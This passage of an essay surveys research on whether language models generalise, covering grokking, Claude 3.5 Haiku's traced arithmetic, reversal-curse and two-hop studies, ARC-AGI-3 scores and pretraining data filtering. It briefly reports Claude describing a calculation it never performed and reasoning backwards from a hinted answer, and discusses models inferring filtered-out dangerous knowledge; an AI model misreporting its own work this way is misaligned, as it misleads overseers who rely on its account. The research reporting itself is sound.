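### A network that adds on a circle

The task was addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 70 plus 60 is 130, so the answer is 17. There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible pairs of numbers. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network of the type used in language models on 30 per cent of them, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 71 comes after 70.

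The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it had not seen, as we would expect if it had memorised the answers. Its accuracy on the unseen sums stayed low for thousands of passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100 per cent after about 10,000. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues studied the weights and found that the network had learned to place the numbers around several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × k × a/113. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. No separate step is needed to subtract 113, because subtracting it changes the angle by a whole number of turns and leaves the position on the circle the same. The main network they studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

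Take 70 + 60 on the circle with frequency 14. After removing full turns, 70 sits at A = 242.1° and 60 at B = 156.1°. The network represents these angles by their cosines and sines, which are −0.468 and −0.884 for A, and −0.914 and 0.405 for B. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.428 + 0.358 = 0.786

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.808 − 0.189 = 0.619

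These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, which is where 17 sits on that circle.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the total. The number 17 gets the maximum score of 1, but 25 is only 3.2° away and gets 0.998, so one circle would barely separate them. On the circle with frequency 35, however, 25 is almost opposite 17 and scores −0.990. If all five circles count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores about 1.4.

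Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting parts of the network's calculation. Without the five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing. When they deleted the other 95 per cent of frequencies, it did slightly better than before. The circles had developed gradually, well before the test scores improved. The training method included weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, and the sudden improvement came as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Grokking did not occur without weight decay or something similar.

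The training data contained none of the 8,939 test sums and no trigonometry. The training sums did not logically imply the missing answers either, since a table with a mistake in one of the hidden entries would have fitted them equally well. The network had to generalise from examples, and it did so correctly. But every number in the test had appeared in other sums during training. If the researchers had left the number 58 out of training, nothing would have led the network to put it in the right place on any circle.

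Networks sometimes learn a rule before they memorise examples. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, models learned an invented grammar before memorising its sentences. Another of their experiments used 250 made-up words. Any of the 50 words in one group could come before any of the 50 in a second group, and the researchers left some of these pairs out of the training data. Within about 1,000 training steps, a medium-sized model learned to predict the second group after the first, even in pairs it had never seen. The researchers then gave it artificial inputs whose numerical values lay between those of the vocabulary words and matched none of them. The model treated each input like the vocabulary words nearest to it. As in the grammar experiment, the larger models got worse after much more training on the same data.

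A rule can also be hard to recognise. Earlier researchers looked for circles in networks that multiply modulo a prime and found a confusing mixture of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had used the wrong mathematical tool. Modulo 113, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For instance, 3^4 is 81, and 3^8 leaves a remainder of 7. You can therefore multiply 81 by 7 by adding the exponents 4 and 8 and looking up 3^12, which leaves a remainder of 2. The network in the paper turns multiplication into addition in the same way. Failing to find a rule inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the network has none. There also isn't always a single rule to find. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce different mechanisms for the same task.

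### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a commercial model when it answers a short question, though nobody can yet fully explain how one works. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the total, while another works out its last digit exactly. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, because 6 and 9 give a total ending in 5.

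The last digit appears to come from memory. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a review by the blogger ht0324 of the technical paper behind this work, describes "lookup table" features, such as one that responds to inputs ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. But a table of last digits needs only 100 entries to cover all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. The entry for 6 and 9 helps with 36 + 59, 16 + 29 and 79 other sums. Children also memorise the sums of single digits and use them in longer additions, and we don't usually say that they are only repeating examples.

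When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the usual school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of calculating. Books and websites often describe the school method, so if models only reproduced their training text, we would expect Claude to use that method as well as describe it.

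A method like Haiku's could also explain why GPT-3 added two-digit numbers well but usually failed on five-digit ones. The method needs an estimate of the sum to within a range of ten. That is easy when the sum is below 200, but for a five-digit sum the estimate has to be accurate to about one part in ten thousand. Without that accuracy, the model needs separate ways to find the middle digits, and these depend on carrying. GPT-3 may have failed for some other reason, but a model can have a real method that works only on short problems.

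Anthropic's tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it with this method. When they gave Claude a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

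### Which documents affect an answer

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, approached the question through the training data. They wanted to know which documents had done most to make a model give a particular answer. The direct way to find out is to remove a document, train the model again and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. They used an approximation called an influence function:

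influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

θ represents the model's weights, and L(x, θ) is the penalty the model receives on document x. The gradient of L, ∇L, shows how training on x pushes the weights. H⁻¹ adjusts that push because the overall penalty rises steeply when some weights change and barely at all when others do. The function f is the logarithm of the probability the model gives its answer, so ∇f shows how much the answer depends on each weight. A score of 1 means the document multiplied the answer's probability by about 2.7.

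Ruis and colleagues studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million documents from the models' shared pretraining data, about 2.5 billion tokens, for their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. One factual question was when the Beinecke Library opened. The reasoning questions involved simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points or solving a linear equation. For each question, they searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer.

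| Questions whose answer was in the 500 most influential documents | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic reasoning questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in sampled documents outside the top 500. Those documents were available to the models in training but had little influence on their replies.

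Documents that showed how to do the calculation had more influence. Pages explaining the method in mathematics or code were among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. This pattern was mostly absent among factual questions, and among control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning.

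A defender of the four-step argument can fairly point out that the slope formula was in the data. The study supports the original claim less well than a weaker one, that models get their methods from their training text. But a method for finding slopes, like the calculator program in Chiang's example, gives answers that appear nowhere in the data. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) adds some evidence that methods can be learned separately from facts. In its experiments, language models trained on abstract, structured data before any ordinary text learned more from the text, code and mathematics that came afterwards.

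Ruis and colleagues examined only a small part of the pretraining data and none of the later training. Their sample may have missed rare documents that were the most influential for the reasoning questions. They think this unlikely, because the documents they found were so relevant and the same ones repeatedly helped with similar questions. They also chose kinds of problem that the models got right at least 80 per cent of the time, so the study can't show how models handle difficult problems. They don't deny that models sometimes retrieve answers to problems that appeared often in training.

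### When small changes lead to wrong answers

A model that has learned a general method should do equally well on common and rare versions of the same task. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It did much better with a shift of thirteen places, which people often use online to hide spoilers, than with rarer shifts that are no harder. Even with the shift of thirteen, it decoded 51 per cent of messages when the hidden text was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. GPT-4 seems to have been partly decoding the messages and partly guessing what a sentence would probably say. Looking up stored answers doesn't explain the results, since most of the messages were new.

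McCoy's group later repeated the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It did far better than the earlier models on rare versions of the tasks, but it still performed better on likely sentences than on unlikely ones.

Word problems provide another test. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used templates to change the names and numbers in a popular set of school mathematics problems without changing the reasoning. Many models scored lower on the new versions. The researchers also added details that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Details like this reduced scores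 by up to 65 per cent, though o1-preview's score fell by less than a fifth.

Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in 2025 that, for most of the individual models, the drop after changing names and numbers was small enough to be due to chance. That is a good objection to the first result, but chance cannot explain drops of 65 per cent. The kiwi mistake seems to come from having learned that school problems seldom include a number that isn't needed. Children make the same mistake for the same reason. The mistake shows that a model can rely on a habit that usually works, and that a test won't reveal the habit if it leads to the right answer on every question.

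A second Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested the reasoning models of the time on puzzles of increasing size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The models solved small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size, even when the prompt included the method. One model could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only a handful in a river-crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution. The researchers suggested that larger versions of the river-crossing puzzle were rare on the web.

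Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no model could have passed. Lawsen also pointed out that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions wouldn't fit within the models' output limits, and that models could write a short program to produce them. A 15-disc solution takes 32,767 moves, or more than 300,000 tokens at ten tokens a move. But the models already failed at around ten discs, where the solution takes only 1,023 moves, so the output limit can't be the whole explanation.

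Small slips may account for some of the rest. A system that applies the rule correctly 999 times out of 1,000 will get through 1,023 moves without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time. A model that fails a long puzzle may therefore still have learned the rule, even though it can't be relied on to carry it out.

Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues made a broader claim in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). They trained small language models from scratch to transform strings of letters and write out their steps. The models did well on problems like those in training. When a problem combined the transformations in a new way, or was longer than the training examples, the steps often still looked sensible but led to a wrong answer. The software engineer Sean Goedecke objected that we can learn little about commercial models from such tiny ones. The objection has some force,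 but Nanda's network was also tiny and did learn a rule. Its training examples included every number and were spread across the whole addition table, while Zhao and colleagues deliberately tested their models on kinds of problem they had left out of training. Both results could hold for large models, which would then be reliable on new cases surrounded by familiar ones and less reliable on cases further from the training data.

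All of these studies tested models that are now old. Tests that could not have been in the training data can show how newer models handle unfamiliar problems.

### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, to test how well a system handles problems it has never seen. A typical puzzle in its first two versions shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape, or to let objects fall. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the next puzzle has a different rule.

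Competitors' scores on these tests are quickly nearing the maximum. In 2025 the best entry in the annual contest solved 24 per cent of the private puzzles in the second version, ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that this year's winner, Yi-Chia Chen, solved 91.25 per cent and that four teams scored above 85 per cent. According to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, Chen's system had no internet access and ran on open-source AI.

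The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level is the number of actions a capable human beginner needs divided by the number the model takes, with the result squared and capped at 1. A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1 per cent, even though it completes the level. People solved all the games, while every leading model scored below 1 per cent at launch.

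| 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

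The early failures came partly from mistaking new problems for familiar ones. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models repeatedly mistook new games for Tetris, Pong or other old ones. GPT-5.5 thought a game about combinations of keys might be Breakout, in which a player knocks out bricks with a ball, and wasted its moves on that theory. Opus 4.7 made a different kind of mistake in a game about painting. It worked out that one control turned a container and another poured paint, but never realised that it had to turn the container to aim the paint.

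By September, such failures were much rarer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Astra wrote down how each game worked as a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the position. Those notes are much better evidence of rule-learning than the score alone, because they describe a particular game the model had just encountered.

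The two columns of scores show how much depends on what a model can remember. The official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, which made it hard to work out a game because the model lost track of why it had tried each experiment. When OpenAI let the same model keep its reasoning and summarise older material, its score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet accepted settings of this kind as long as they were available to all users and had not been developed for the test. The weights were identical in both runs, so the lower score didn't mean the model was incapable of finding the rules.

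### Whether the new puzzles are really new

ARC Prize keeps some of its games hidden so that developers can't train on those exact games, but they can still train on thousands of similar ones. *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025) cites a finding that models correctly used the colour scheme of ARC's older puzzles without being told what it was, which suggests that their training data included ARC material.

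The same worry applies to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its success on ARC-AGI-3 with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, where it improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it must have recognised them from elsewhere. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this fits a model trained on data specific to the genre, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

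Software around a model can also supply the solution. Using a program that people had written for one known ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game but zero on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize therefore excludes software designed for its test from the official results. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a more general setup, which preserved the model's own reasoning without adding advice about the games.

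Even a very small model can do well on the older ARC puzzles with specialised training. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data, including altered copies of the examples. It solved about 76 per cent of the public test puzzles in the first version of ARC but only about 17 per cent in the second. Each puzzle has its own rule, so the network must have learned something more general than a list of answers, although what it learned worked poorly on the harder second set.

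The companies haven't published enough about their training data for outsiders to tell how much of the 2026 improvement came from practice on similar games. I think the results are too strong to come from simply recognizing old games, since a wrong analogy wastes moves and Astra usually wasted fewer than people did. The results don't settle how far the ability extends beyond short games with clear rules. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, which Faisal says will test whether systems can create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

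### How a rule differs from a stock of near-matches

For some tasks, a model doesn't have room to store every answer. There are about 4 billion different pairs of five-digit numbers, ignoring order, and each sum takes about 17.5 bits to record, so storing them all would take about 70 billion bits. Based on the estimate from the memorisation experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters could store less than half of that. If such a model reliably added five-digit numbers without tools, it could not be looking up the sums.

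A stock of near-matches is harder to rule out, because the model needs to store only some cases and adjust them, but the adjustment also requires a procedure. Suppose a model has stored 41,200 + 35,100 = 76,300 and has to add 41,207 and 35,106. It must work out that the new total is 13 larger, which is itself addition. The further a problem is from the nearest stored one, the more the model has to compute, and at some distance it makes little sense to say that the model is repeating an example.

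Altering a problem can help show whether a model has learned a rule or is repeating examples, depending on what is altered. If a word problem says that Oliver picked 44 kiwis, changing the number to 47 will trip up a model that memorized the answer, but not one that memorized a template with gaps for the numbers. Adding an irrelevant number, such as how many of the kiwis are small, will trip up a model whose template uses every number. A game with an unfamiliar combination of rules can't be solved by recalling known games. Success at such a game is far stronger evidence of rule learning than success with changed numbers, but only if the model hasn't been trained on thousands of similar combinations. Examining the network's internal workings gives stronger evidence still, but so far researchers have done that completely only for very small networks.

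Whether a model applies a general rule or adjusts a stored example to fit a new problem matters little for step 3 of the four-step argument, because both methods can produce correct answers that the training data did not state. The difference does matter to someone deciding whether to trust an answer. A general rule should keep working on unusual cases, whereas a method built on near-matches is most likely to fail on problems that nobody has written about.

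## What models can infer when a fact is missing from their data

A network that has learned addition can supply a sum missing from its training data, because the other sums show how addition works. Other families' records don't show who Ruth's grandmother was, so to infer that she was Agnes Holt, a model has to combine a fact from the parish register with one from the newspaper.

A model can combine the facts in two ways. It may do so within the single run through its layers that produces a token, using only what training stored in its weights. Or it can write out its reasoning. Once it has written that Ruth's father was Peter Holt, Peter's name is part of its input, and it only has to recall Peter's mother. Current reasoning models routinely write such steps, so tests that forbid them are a poor guide to what those models can work out.

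### The reversal curse

The simplest inference is to reverse a fact. If Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*, then the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models trained on the first statement could produce the second. The researchers invented both the director and the film, so neither could have been in a model's earlier training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that put the name first and 30 that put the description first, each in 30 different wordings. They also included other facts in both orders, in separate documents, to show the model that such statements can be reversed.

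When a question followed the order of the training text, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right description 50 per cent of the time and the right name 96.7 per cent of the time. When the question reversed that order, its scores were 0.0 and 0.1 per cent. Given a description in the reversed test, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. The result was the same with larger datasets and a different family of models.

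Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79 per cent of the time. When they gave it those parents' names and asked for the celebrity child, it answered correctly 33 per cent of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son when given her name. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing personal details, but Meta's Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

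The failure is in recall, since a model can easily work out "B is A" when "A is B" is in its prompt. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two terms doesn't always give a valid inference. For example, it doesn't follow from every violin being an instrument that every instrument is a violin. A model that reversed every statement would therefore make many mistakes.

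Earlier researchers took the curse as a sign that models of this type memorise facts and don't learn general rules. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, challenge that view. They analyse a network with a single layer, simplified so that it gives equal attention to the person s and the relation r in a question. Its score for a possible answer y is

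score(y) = ½W(y, s) + ½W(y, r)

where W is a table of numbers that training adjusts. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises W(Bob, Alice). But "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on another entry, W(Alice, Bob). Ma and colleagues prove that training on the forward facts alone leaves W(Alice, Bob) equal to W(Carol, Bob) and to the entry for every other wife, so the network has no basis for choosing Alice.

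They then add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which carry no information about who married whom. The training procedure favours tables with a simple overall structure, and the simplest table that fits both kinds of sentence makes W(Alice, Bob) larger than W(Carol, Bob). The proof assumes that the network already treats "wife" as the opposite of "husband", as it might after pretraining. In an experiment with a pretrained model of a billion parameters, adding these sentences raised the success rate on reversed facts from near zero to 50 per cent, so the model was giving answers that its new training data implied but never stated.

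Other remedies look more like storing each fact twice. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, confirmed that models with ordinary training score close to zero on reversed facts. They then trained Gemma 3, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters, on sentences with a gap, each followed by the same sentence in full. The model could then reverse 45 per cent of facts about fictional celebrities and 17 per cent of comparisons between nonsense words. The score returned to zero if the gap never fell on the name the test asked for. Inside the network, a fact and its reverse looked no more closely related than two unrelated facts. The researchers conclude that the model had probably stored two separate entries, though they looked only for simple, linear connections between them.

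In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reduced the problem by training models on every text both forwards and backwards, leaving names intact. They argue that more ordinary text won't solve it, because a few facts come up constantly but most are rare. A rare fact may appear in only one order on the entire internet.

Written reasoning doesn't automatically help here. A model asked about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could list famous actors and recall each one's mother until it found a match, but this works only if the list includes Tom Cruise. The same difficulty arises with the Holt family. Suppose the register puts Agnes's name before Peter's, and the notice puts Peter's before Ruth's. A question about Agnes's grandchildren follows the order of names in both documents, while a question about Ruth's grandmother reverses it.

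### Joining two facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided the problem of order and tested only whether models could join facts. They invented 693 pairs of facts. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay comes from a city called Showing. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on questions about each fact separately. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included a question that joined the two facts, such as which city Russ's spouse comes from, with answers both with and without written steps. The researchers then tested the models on joined questions about the other 243 pairs.

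The models did well when they wrote out steps before answering. All four did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, even though they had learned the separate facts.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the models fail because of a mismatch in how the network represents Hay. Learning about Russ's marriage prepares the network to produce the name "Hay", while learning about the birthplace prepares it to respond when it reads that name. Writing the name down turns the output into an input, so the mismatch no longer matters. The order of the network's layers probably doesn't explain the failure. The layers run in a fixed order, so the marriage has to be stored in an earlier layer than the birthplace for the network to find Hay before looking up where Hay was born. But if training scattered the facts at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and the models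 should have scored around 50 per cent. Balesni and colleagues also trained the early and late layers of Llama separately to force the facts into the right order, and it still failed.

Llama could immediately answer some questions that joined two facts if both had been in the same training document or both were in the prompt. It could also answer some when one fact was taught in the experiment and the other came from pretraining. For example, the researchers taught it that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked about the language's creator. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama recalled more than 99 per cent of the new facts and about 65 per cent of the old ones, and it correctly answered about 20 per cent of the joined questions. It could not have memorised these answers, because nobody had written about, for example, Hassan-Virtanen and Scala's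 creator together.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports a more thorough failure. The researchers trained small models from scratch on facts about 100,000 invented people, including each person's birthday, employer, friend and enemy. The models correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about single facts but only about 1 per cent of questions that combined facts, such as when somebody's friend was born.

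The researchers then added joined facts about some of the people to the pretraining text, in nine different formats. The best format raised the score on two-fact questions to 76 per cent for people whose joined facts were in that text, even when the later question-and-answer training left them out. For everyone else, the score stayed at 1 or 2 per cent in every format. Scores on three-fact questions stayed that low for everyone. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations about particular people rather than a general method of joining facts, and that a model needs to see people in joined contexts during pretraining before it can join facts about them.

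The Hassan-Virtanen result is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of that conclusion, because she had never appeared in a joined context either. The intermediate fact may explain the difference. Llama's training data presumably included a great deal about Scala, from many angles, whereas in the study by Karmim and colleagues, the friends of people who had never appeared in a joined context had never appeared in one themselves. Llama 3 8B is also about ten times the size of the largest model they trained, although they argue that size would not change their result.

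Anthropic's researchers have looked inside a model as it joined two facts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model may have memorized a sentence linking Dallas with Austin, or identified Texas as the state containing Dallas and then retrieved its capital.

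The researchers traced the answer through the network's features, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular ideas. The features for Dallas activated those for Texas, which combined with the features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but those for capitals barely changed. They then ran a similar sentence about Oakland to find the features for California, and replaced the Texas features with them. The original sentence still mentioned Dallas, but the model now answered "Sacramento".

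A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce Sacramento, so the model must have used the state as an intermediate step. The researchers found that it also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Their tracing method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successful cases. The answer was also hardly missing from the training data, since many web pages mention both cities. The experiment shows that a commercial model can join two facts in a single run, but it doesn't measure how often the model does so when nobody has joined them before.

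### Evidence spread over thousands of documents

A developer might remove a dangerous fact from a model's training data but leave hints about it scattered through other documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a model could infer the fact from such hints without writing out any reasoning.

Researchers gave five well-known cities code names and trained GPT-3.5 further on 25,225 short exchanges about where those cities were. One exchange put City 50337 at 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. That distance places the city on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city usually narrows it down to the two points where the circles cross, and a third distance picks out one of them. They used only reference cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't guess from a near neighbour. They also added small errors to the distances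 so that the figures wouldn't match any the model had memorised.

City 50337 was a code name for Paris, but no training document contained that fact or a question about which city it was. Yet when the researchers asked ten copies of the model, each trained with different code names, to identify the places, the copies named the right city 56 per cent of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred. On questions about local food, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57 per cent when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

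GPT-3.5 essentially failed at this task when the researchers put up to 200 of the exchanges in its prompt and asked for an immediate answer. The models therefore probably worked out the cities during training rather than when they read the question. This may be easier than linking Russ to Showing because of the training penalty. If a network treats City 50337 as Paris, its predictions improve on about 5,000 training examples, so training pushes the weights in that direction. Connecting Russ's marriage to Hay's birthplace doesn't improve its predictions on any training example.

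In another task, each training document showed one input and one output of a function whose name was a random string of letters. After training on only these pairs, GPT-3.5 could often write out the function, such as "add 14". It could also find the input from the output, which seems to conflict with the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned how to undo an addition in pretraining, but could not have learned there which name belongs to an invented film.

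In a third task, each document recorded the result of tossing a coin that was biased towards heads. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell, with 90 per cent confidence, whether such a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The models rarely stated the right figure with much confidence, but those trained on the 80 per cent coin gave 80 per cent a higher probability than those trained on the 70 per cent coin did. The researchers could use this difference to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly. The models must have combined evidence from many documents, because a single toss reveals almost nothing about the bias.

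The models struggled with more complicated functions and did poorly, though better than chance, when the training data mixed two functions without naming either. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 probably could not infer dangerous knowledge this way, because real documents are far messier than a list of distances.

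Later work has found that models can draw conclusions about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models to choose the riskier of two options. Some of the models then described themselves as risky, although their training had only involved making choices. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can also use facts from earlier training to explain examples in later training.

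### Removing text before training

Developers can test the four-step argument on a larger scale by deleting documents from the training data. If a model can output only what its data contained, it should lose any ability that depended on the deleted text.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data and removed text related to the misuse of biology from the data for the others. To find that text, they used another model to list key terms from 24,453 relevant documents, then flagged every training document that contained two or more of those terms. Their stronger filter deleted all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42 per cent of the main training data and 9.36 per cent of the data for a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a second program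 to classify the final stage's flagged documents by their content, and deleted 4.96 per cent of that stage's data. Other text replaced the deleted documents to keep the amount of training data the same.

To measure what the models had lost, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could have harmful uses. The questions are harmless and stand in for more dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, which makes the set a badly flawed test. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also put 1,076 questions in a second format, in which they showed the model each answer separately and compared the probabilities it gave them.

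In the second format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but still showed some apparent knowledge. Filtering caused no overall loss on tests outside biology, which covered subjects such as law and history, common sense about everyday objects, and the ability to follow a long passage.

O'Brien and colleagues then used another AI model to help write 1,000 new questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary. They lacked the filtered-out facts but could still understand and use information about the subject. The researchers add that anybody who can give a model such documents could also read them without it, which limits the extra help the model provides.

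Anthropic ran a similar experiment in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a small language model to score every training document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed the documents above a threshold and trained models with and without them. Accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions about harmful subjects fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

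(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

At that threshold, the filter did not significantly change the model's scores in ordinary chemistry and biology, general knowledge, mathematics, prose or code. A loss of a third is modest, though, and the unfiltered model had little harmful knowledge to begin with. Good filters are also hard to build. In a preliminary test, the method that best recognised harmful documents used a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on their filter, the trained model scored slightly better on the harmful questions than the unfiltered one. They suspect the artificial documents in the preliminary test were too unlike real ones.

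Companies have begun to filter the data for models they release. OpenAI wrote in its documentation for an open model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), that it had removed harmful text from the pretraining data, especially text about hazardous biology. Stella Biderman, who worked on "Deep Ignorance", told Fortune that AI companies reveal very little about this filtering.

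### Which gaps a model can fill

The filtering results support part of the claim. Once the researchers had removed the clues in the answer options, the models didn't infer enough of the missing biology from the remaining 90 per cent or so of documents to beat guessing. The knowledge that survived in Anthropic's experiment could come from documents the filter missed, clues in the questions or inference, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

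But the filtered models had little chance to infer anything. Some of the questions ask what researchers observed in a particular experiment, and if the filter removes every account of that experiment, the remaining text may contain little that helps answer the question. Filtering then moves the fact from the second sense of "absent" towards the fourth, where nothing in the data helps. Paris was different because thousands of documents contained relevant evidence. Both studies also scored immediate answers from fairly small models, so they can't show what a stronger model could work out by reasoning in writing.

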